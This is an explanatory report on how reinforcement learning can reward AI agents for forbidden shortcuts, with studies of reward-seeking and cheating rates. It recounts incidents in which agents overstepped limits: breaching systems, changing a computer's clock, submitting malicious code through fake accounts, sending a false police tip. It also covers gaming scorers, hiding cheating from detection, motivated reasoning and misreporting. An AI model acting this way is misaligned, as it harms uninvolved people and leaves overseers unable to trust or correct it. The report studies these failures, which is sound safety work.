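Training works more like selective breeding than like giving the model a prize for a high score. The breeder decides which animals reproduce, and the animals need not know why. A comment on the essay *Models don't get reward* points out that a model may not be trying to maximise anything. If it is, training produced that tendency, and the model may be maximising something other than reward.

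Developers have good reason to want persistence. On a hard but solvable task, an agent that tries a tenth approach sometimes passes where one that quits after three would fail, and training rightly favours the more persistent agent. Persistence becomes a problem when a task has no permitted solution.

### One forbidden success in 16 attempts

Suppose an agent must fill in a table from a file, but the file is missing. The answers are stored elsewhere on the same computer, where the instructions forbid the agent to look. The agent makes 16 attempts, and the scorer gives 1 for a correct table and 0 for anything else.

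| What the agent did | Attempts | Score | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked in forbidden places and copied the answers | 1 | 1 | +3.87 |
| Looked in forbidden places and found nothing | 5 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Kept to the rules until it ran out of time | 5 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Reported that the file was missing and stopped | 5 | 0 | −0.26 |

The average score is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ 3.87, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26.

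Training penalizes the five honest reports as much as the five failed searches. If all 16 attempts had failed, every score would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. A broken task is therefore harmless in training until an attempt passes in the wrong way, after which the task teaches the model only to pass in that way.

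Forbidden successes may be very rare at first. If one attempt in 1,000 is a forbidden success, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain one. But a run with 10,000 groups would contain about 160 of these successes, and each makes the next more likely. Training also reinforces a success more strongly when few other attempts in its group pass. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +4, compared with +1 for each success when eight pass. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, an essay based on a simple simulation, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try early on.

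Training also reinforces whatever else the model did in the successful attempt. In the example, six attempts looked in forbidden places. Their average advantage is (3.87 − 5 × 0.26) / 6, or about +0.43, while the other ten average −0.26. So the model becomes more inclined to search where it shouldn't, even though five of those six attempts failed.

Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They show that it follows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For any trait that is visible in a model's output, such as flattery,

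change in the trait's average level = covariance of *w* and *s*

where *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and *w* is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when the outputs that training makes more likely also tend to show more of the trait. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that the scorer ignored became more common when it tended to accompany good answers, and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that none of the answers showed could not spread at all.

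The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from another person, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints came to influence the model. The experiment supports the mechanism, but because the model is so small, it can't show how strong the mechanism is in a leading model.

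### When continuing pays

Whether training favours stopping depends on how the scorer treats it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and an honest stop earns *s*. The forbidden route passes undetected with probability *q*. The scorer catches it with probability *d* and then deducts a penalty *c*. On a task with no permitted solution, continuing pays when

q − d × c > s

When *s* and *d* are both zero, this becomes *q* > 0. Even a tiny chance of success then makes continuing better than stopping, and the size of the penalty doesn't matter because the penalty never applies.

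| Reward for stopping (*s*) | Chance of passing undetected (*q*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Penalty (*c*) | *q* − *dc* | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 | Continuing |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | Continuing |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | Stopping |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2 | −0.10 | Stopping |

Penalties alone are not enough, despite what the last row might suggest. They can discourage the forbidden route, but they give the agent no reason to report a fault, because an agent that reports one still scores the same as one that wastes hours within the rules.

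Detection can also make cheating harder to catch. The formula treats *q* and *d* as fixed, but an agent can change both by hiding what it did. If a scorer catches only clumsy cheating, training favours careful cheating. The agents in the July attack expected a strict scorer and spent much of their effort looking for ways to fool it.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

Broken tasks like the one in the example occur in real training. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent worked on it for a long time, and tried and failed to get internet access through the software service that OpenAI's agents later used as a message board. OpenAI says that it tries to repair such tasks, but that unstable systems and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every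 task in a very large run has a permitted solution.

After the July attack, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the written reasoning and actions in millions of past attempts. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. OpenAI describes two cases in which the scorer rewarded this. In one, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and scored well. In its reasoning, the agent briefly considered whether this was allowed, then moved on, writing, "We just need solve. Fine."

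Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a specific time stamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was using and changed its time. This case is close to the worked example because the agent had no permitted way to do the task and was rewarded for using a forbidden one.

The overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed roughly level during training, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate training, in which agents learned to work together using an official tool.

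These findings fit the theory well but don't prove it. A more skilled model will find more loopholes even if it is no more willing to use them, so some of the increase may reflect growing ability. Comparing two training runs, one with the loopholes and one without, would give much stronger evidence. The company says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to how the model behaved in July. It adds that developers often want an agent to find a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to punish.

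### Siding with the scorer

A model that tries to please its scorer and a model that tries to do what its developers want will behave identically whenever the scorer rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what models believe about their scorers. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the scorer rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then did the same tasks, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the documents.

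The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model that reads about its scorer in a prompt may suspect that it is being tested. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that.

The researchers compared an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run for capabilities, with no safety training. In the clearest test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

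| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the scorer rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the scorer rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage rests on about 300 trials, so luck can't explain the change. A broader set of 14 coding tests used harmless preferences, such as a preference for one of two equivalent ways to write a loop. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the scorer's supposed preference over that of users or developers, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Training mainly increased the weight the model gave to the scorer's opinion, since its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

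Training a model to cheat made its behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the scorer. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and a version of it trained in reward hacking. Beliefs about the scorer shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the trained version's by 86.

The later o3 version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the scorer rewards completion, so it apparently already behaved as if completion was what counted. The 9% rate is more encouraging because it shows that the same model could keep a promise almost every time. But its honesty depended on believing that a scorer rewarded honesty, which gives little assurance that it would be honest in work that nobody scores.

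*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 with the same method and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. This was a course project on a different model, and Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3 did, but the finding is still a good reason not to assume that all such training makes models side with their scorers.

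### Why a general strategy might win

The difference between o3 and Olmo may be due to how varied their training was. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only when that kind comes up, while working out what the scorer will accept can help on every task. If a run divides its time equally among 100 kinds of task, each of these tricks gets 1% of the practice and the general strategy can get all of it. The general strategy may therefore become more common than the tricks, even if the model rarely used it at the start.

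*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model. In this model, thinking about reward always comes to dominate if training is varied enough, and the less likely an AI is to think about reward at the outset, the more variety it takes. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where such thinking dominates from those where it doesn't.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The paper, co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also reports tests of the framework on several training set-ups and models.

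If real training behaves like the simple model in *Physics of RL*, developers face a difficult tradeoff. Training on varied tasks is the standard cure for a model that has learned a narrow trick, because the trick stops working on new tasks, but it does not cure a model that has learned to work out what each scorer rewards. Højmark and colleagues likewise argue that a model that guesses this correctly gets full marks, so training has nothing to penalise.

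### Cheating rates in December 2026

Published rates don't show that the most heavily trained models cheat most, as they should if this kind of training always produced cheating. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds rates for several other models.

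| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, though the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, since both models cheated in only a handful of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models and also among those that cheated least, so a model can be very skilled at checkable tasks without cheating often. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A developer's training choices evidently matter a great deal.

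Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with a scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone. An agent could do this without considering a score, because it misjudged the scope of its task, so the rates include both poor judgment and deliberate cheating.

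A low rate is also harder to interpret for a model that tries to please its scorer, because such a model will behave well if it recognises the test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training, but a model could still notice that a situation looks artificial.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the claim that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The best support for this is an Anthropic study in August, also mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The claim is less convincing for a single deleted file, which may be just a careless error.

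### A goal, a habit or a response to context

A persistent agent might have a lasting goal of scoring well, which it would pursue in any setting and by whatever means worked. It might just have a habit, such as trying another route whenever one is blocked, which would continue even where it brought no reward. Or it might persist mainly in situations that resemble its training. A goal is the most dangerous, because the agent will look for new methods when somebody blocks the old ones.

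The later version of o3 broke its promise either 87% or 9% of the time, depending on what it had read. A pure habit would not change with the model's beliefs about the scorer, so this model was not acting from habit alone. The earlier version looks more habitual, since its rate differed by only 16 percentage points. However, sensitivity to the scorer doesn't establish what a model ultimately wants, if it wants anything. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might please its scorer for the sake of the score or to protect some other aim from being trained away, and that their method can't tell these apart. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

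Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts checked. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% when counting honest passes alone. A plain request to solve the puzzles legitimately did not stop the cheating. With a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from an initial 33.0% to 8.5%.

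That is a large effect, but much smaller than the hundredfold drop OpenAI saw when it gave models its customers' harness and instructions. The two experiments measured different things, since most of the cheating Kouremetis found was less drastic than breaking into outside systems. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four of the 22 cheated more when warned. Warnings also led models to search the web for answers less and probe the test's own systems more. An agent with a simple habit of searching the web would probably have stopped. Switching to another forbidden method looks more like pursuit of a goal, at least for the length of one task.

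Asking models about their cheating has not shown whether they recognise it. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in hacking tests and found that all five models it tested cheated. It treats its counts as minimums because the monitor misses some cases. When the institute asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They may not have recognised the cheating, or they may have given the answer they expected to be best received.

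On this evidence, training can produce a tendency to do what the scorer rewards, though the tendency is stronger in some models and settings. Nobody has shown that this tendency persists as a goal from one task to the next. Researchers could test this by giving agents long tasks and convincing evidence that nobody will score the work. An agent that persists out of habit would keep working, while one that cared only about its score would have no reason to.

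### Paying agents to stop

To try to fix this, OpenAI is expanding its use of scorers that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These scorers reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The example of the missing file shows what this could do. Suppose each of the five honest reports earns half a mark. The advantages become:

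| Scoring rule | Copied answers | Each honest report | Each other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a correct answer earns anything | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| An honest report earns 0.5 | +2.56 | +0.92 | −0.72 |
| An honest report earns 0.5 and the scorer deducts 1 for copying | −3.01 | +1.12 | −0.26 |

Under the second rule, training favours honest reports, but it favours copying more. Rewarding the AI for stopping works best when there is also some way to catch cheating.

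When no attempt cheats, even a small reward for stopping honestly can train the model to stop. If five of 16 attempts stop honestly and the other 11 fail, each stop gets an advantage of about +1.48, whether the reward is 0.5 or 0.01, because the method divides by the spread of the scores. Without that reward, all 16 attempts would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from them.

A small reward also keeps the agent from giving up too easily on solvable tasks. If the agent has a probability *p* of solving such a task honestly, continuing has the higher expected reward only if *p* is greater than *s*. With *s* at 0.3, training would teach the agent to give up on any task it had less than a 30% chance of solving, including the hard problems that developers most want it to learn. An agent could also claim that difficult tasks were broken, which would be a new kind of reward hacking.

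Developers can avoid both problems by deliberately breaking some tasks and rewarding an agent for stopping only if the task is one they broke. This gives them an answer key, so they can check part of the agent's judgment about when to stop. But agents might learn to spot signs of deliberate sabotage and miss accidental faults. Developers also have no answer key for tasks such as the 198 unsolved hacking puzzles.

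The remedy also works only if the model sometimes stops when it should. The simulation by Soubki and colleagues showed that training can't spread a behaviour that never occurs, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on anything. A developer may first have to show a model examples of stopping at the right time. OpenAI plans to add more material about unauthorised access and harm to outsiders to the earlier stage of training, when models learn from text, which might help.

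OpenAI announced these scorers without giving any results. The nearest published evidence concerns broader traits. An earlier OpenAI study found that rewarding truthfulness, acceptance of correction and openness about uncertainty improved a model's behaviour on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the study with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, using 100 rounds of training, each with 32 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt. The model improved on the rewarded traits in subjects it had not practised, did better on general alignment tests and became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona.

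The same training had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their invented training scenarios were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Neither study tested whether an agent stops when a task is impossible. A model can be truthful in conversation and still keep trying to solve an impossible puzzle.

OpenAI's November models had low cheating rates, which is consistent with a successful remedy, since OpenAI said in August that it was building many of these changes into its next models. But it made many other changes at the same time, and Anthropic's models also score well. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same mixture of solvable and secretly broken tasks, and reward only one of them for stopping. Researchers would then need to count how often each copy broke the rules and how often it gave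 up on a task it could have solved.

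## Agents that acted against real people and websites in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents. In three other cases from the middle of 2026, agents working mostly alone acted against people who had nothing to do with their tasks. One Claude model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, another sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. The direct damage was small each time. The malicious code case is the most informative because researchers later replayed it hundreds of times, giving the model different information, and could test whether it had misjudged its target or ignored what it knew.

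### Fake accounts and a malicious code change

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well new models can attack computers. In late July it had seven models try to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym, but from simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

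The Institute had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so Mythos 5 didn't have to escape from anything to reach the internet. The Institute had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reprints the agents' instructions, which included not giving up if their first approach failed. The task put a few computers off limits, but the agents were never told not to deceive people or act against outsiders.

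In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a public site for sharing code, for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It chose one maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

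The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Even if the attack had worked, it would almost certainly not have produced the flag, because the test network had no link to the project.

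The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The test itself had no monitoring, but general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and the Institute stopped every run within an hour. It found that a faulty prompt had made some agents believe that no permitted solution existed, much like the OpenAI agents given impossible puzzles. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the task.

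### A false tip and a breached health portal

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It was not given a hacking task. One page described an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the police. Anderson (2026) identifies the site as PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A person would probably have realised that a false lead in a murder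 case is destructive. The model either didn't realise this or didn't act on it, and we can't tell which from one tip.

The police site flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, 83 days after the model sent it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

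The people affected took even longer to learn of the third case. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

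The Institute noticed Mythos 5 within days because the model's traffic looked odd. A politely filled-in form looks like ordinary web use, so monitoring built to catch hackers may miss it. In both the GitHub and Philadelphia cases, the recipient stopped the harm before the operator knew about it.

### Replaying the attack with more information

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" in its notes, as if the test's designers had invented them. If it sincerely believed that, better information should have stopped it from targeting them. Järviniemi and colleagues at the Institute tested this by changing the notes.

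A model can hold only so much text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary it writes. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people.

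The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the responses of websites and programs, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. In separate trials, they gave the model the same summary but asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

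With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, so the true rate is very likely above 88%.

The researchers then added a section that said the maintainer was real and out of scope, ordered the model not to attack, and told it to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials, or 12%. With so few trials, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%, but the order clearly had an effect that the 16 clarifications did not.

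Other models also attacked after saying that an attack would do harm. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The size of the gap between a model's answers and its behaviour depends on the question. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A question about harm may introduce a concern that the model would not have raised by itself.

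Even the models that stopped typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place, whereas a responsible person would also have tried to undo them.

### Whether the model misjudged or ignored its judgment

An agent that can't tell whether an archive matters to a hospital should leave it alone once told that it does. Mythos 5 received 16 pieces of information like this and carried on, although it could draw the right conclusion from them when asked. This is strong evidence that it didn't simply lack the ability to judge.

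During the task, Mythos 5 often either didn't consider whether the attack was wrong or reached a different conclusion from the one it gave when questioned separately. It is therefore too simple to say that it knew the attack was wrong and did it anyway. Across the models in the replays, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about real harm.

Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was part of the test were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted how often Mythos 5 used each one when asked whether the maintainer was real.

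| Argument that the maintainer was not real | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI tools | 83% | Many real profiles do |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | It assumes that this attack is the solution |
| A real contest would never permit an attack on a stranger | 17% | It assumes that the contest permitted this attack |
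| The date is 2026 | 12% | It really was 2026 |

In the fourth argument, the model used a sound principle, that nobody should attack a stranger, as evidence that the person it was attacking could not be a stranger.

All the invalid arguments the researchers found favored letting the model continue. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would let it finish the task.

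Mythos 5's practice tasks may explain why it first assumed that the maintainer was invented, but not why that assumption grew stronger. The people and companies in a model's practice tasks are usually invented, so it might reasonably start by assuming that any stranger it meets in an exercise is too. That assumption should weaken as evidence against it builds up. The researchers gave Mythos 5 all 16 clarifications, let it continue the attack and questioned it after every turn. The longer it went on, the more often it said that the maintainer was not real. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those 25 runs and judged that the new evidence pointed against any link to the test in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

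The model failed partly because it didn't act on its judgment and partly because its judgment got worse as it pursued the task. It could judge the attack correctly when asked directly, but that ability had little influence on what it did while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training for difficult tasks favoured reasoning that allows the model to finish them, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data. They also rely heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what caused the models' behaviour.

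Another weakness of the replay is that the edited summary still listed next steps, most of which continued the attack. The model therefore read the clarifications alongside a plan that it appeared to have written for itself. An agent with a strong habit of following its own notes might carry out the plan without weighing the facts above it, and might stop if the notes included an instruction to stop. That habit would still be dangerous, but it is a different problem from indifference to the maintainer.

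A developer can't show that an agent is safe by asking it whether an action would be wrong, because Mythos 5 could answer correctly and then take the action. Asking a separate copy of the model to approve each step might work better, but a copy that reads only the agent's notes could inherit its mistakes, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the Hugging Face transcripts. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate attack by Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

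### How unusual the test conditions were

The Institute's main caveat is that the public can't use Mythos 5 under these conditions. The Institute had removed the model's filters, given it open internet access and set it a very hard task, sometimes with a faulty prompt. It accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree" and says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was most surprised that the Institute had used no network restrictions.

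This is a good reason not to treat nine runs in 43 as an estimate of how often agents attack strangers in ordinary use. Another is that an order not to attack prevented most of the attacks in the replay, and a company could easily give its agents such an order.

However, the conditions were less unusual than they sound. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without these filters to invited customers for defensive security work. Agents in ordinary use often have internet access too. A filter only blocks what a model tries to do, so removing it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 tried to deceive someone.

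The caveat doesn't cover the other cases well either. Haiku was filling in web pages under a list of restrictions when it sent the false tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three further incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The models reached the internet because an outside company had made a mistake in its set-up. Anthropic found "biased reasoning" about whether the internet was real, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had seen milder forms of both in earlier tests.

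Testing can also harm outsiders, regardless of what it shows about ordinary use. In October, agents in an evaluation run by the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents reached no private data. Like the GitHub maintainer in the Institute's test, Epoch AI had no say in how permissive the conditions were.

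### Lower attack rates in newer Claude models

To find out how common this behaviour is, the Institute built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models through them several times. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, so the model was already stuck. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
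|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

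GPT-5.5 never attacked, mostly because it saw no practical way to do so. A more skilled model with the same attitude might have attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think greater skill may partly explain why the attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher if the runs had been longer.

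Later Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, and they mostly held back for the right reasons. But they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of whether they behave as their developers intend, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of testing.

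A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. Then

attack rate = (1 − share of runs in which it suspects a test) × 60%

If it suspected a test in half its runs, it would attack in 30% of all runs. Its rate would fall to Mythos 5.1's 0.3% only if it suspected a test in more than 99% of runs. Training therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement, unless the model almost always suspects a test, including when it doesn't write this down. The Institute can't rule that out.

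GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt, so its 32% could overstate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks still broke the limits of its task. In July, Mythos 5 had also written that its target was not real, but the target was a real person, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take harmful actions seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

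## A study of whether capable models fail erratically or consistently

In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. This failure was erratic, whereas a consistent failure is the same mistake on nearly every attempt. The difference matters because an AI with an unwanted goal should keep acting towards that goal, while an AI that is merely unreliable should go wrong in many different ways, most of which achieve nothing.

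Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of several models' error is erratic. They found that the longer a model works, the more its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. They inferred that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal, though this inference is less well supported than the measurements. If it is right, a system with lopsided competence would be less of an adversary than people fear, but also less predictable.

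### The "hot mess" argument

The study grew out of an essay by one of its authors. Many people fear that a superintelligent AI will take over the world to achieve some badly chosen goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this fear assumes more intelligent machines will also be more coherent, meaning that they will act as if they had one consistent set of goals. Humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they change their minds and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that intelligent machines would also be incoherent, or a "hot mess".

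To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists who did not know the hypothesis. Some listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The survey recorded opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that they may also have rated clever creatures as less coherent because their goals are harder to recognise. A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum page, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argued similarly that a complicated system is no less dangerous for being hard to describe, whereas a ball rolling downhill is easy to describe as having the single aim of minimising its energy.

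Even if the theory is right, less coherent machines could be more powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggested roughly this relationship:

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

If a model's total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the share that is effective falls from 50% to 20%, its effective capability still rises from 5 to 20. A commenter in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that people sabotage themselves yet still control the fate of gorillas.

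### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the separate answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

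error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are right on average. Suppose two models each answer a question twice, and the right answer is 100.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 109, 111 | 110 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
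| Erratic | 91, 111 | 101 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 99% |

Each model misses by 9 once and by 11 once, so both have a mean squared error of 101. Averaging 25 answers from the erratic model would divide its variance by 25 and cut its error from 101 to 5. The consistent model always overshoots, so averaging would leave its error at about 100.

On a pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence has an odd property. If a model passes with probability *p*, and it should pass every time, then

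error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The second term is the variance, so error-incoherence is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which equals *p*. A model that passes a test 95% of the time has an error-incoherence of 95% on that test. Rare failures therefore count as almost entirely erratic, even if they are deliberate.

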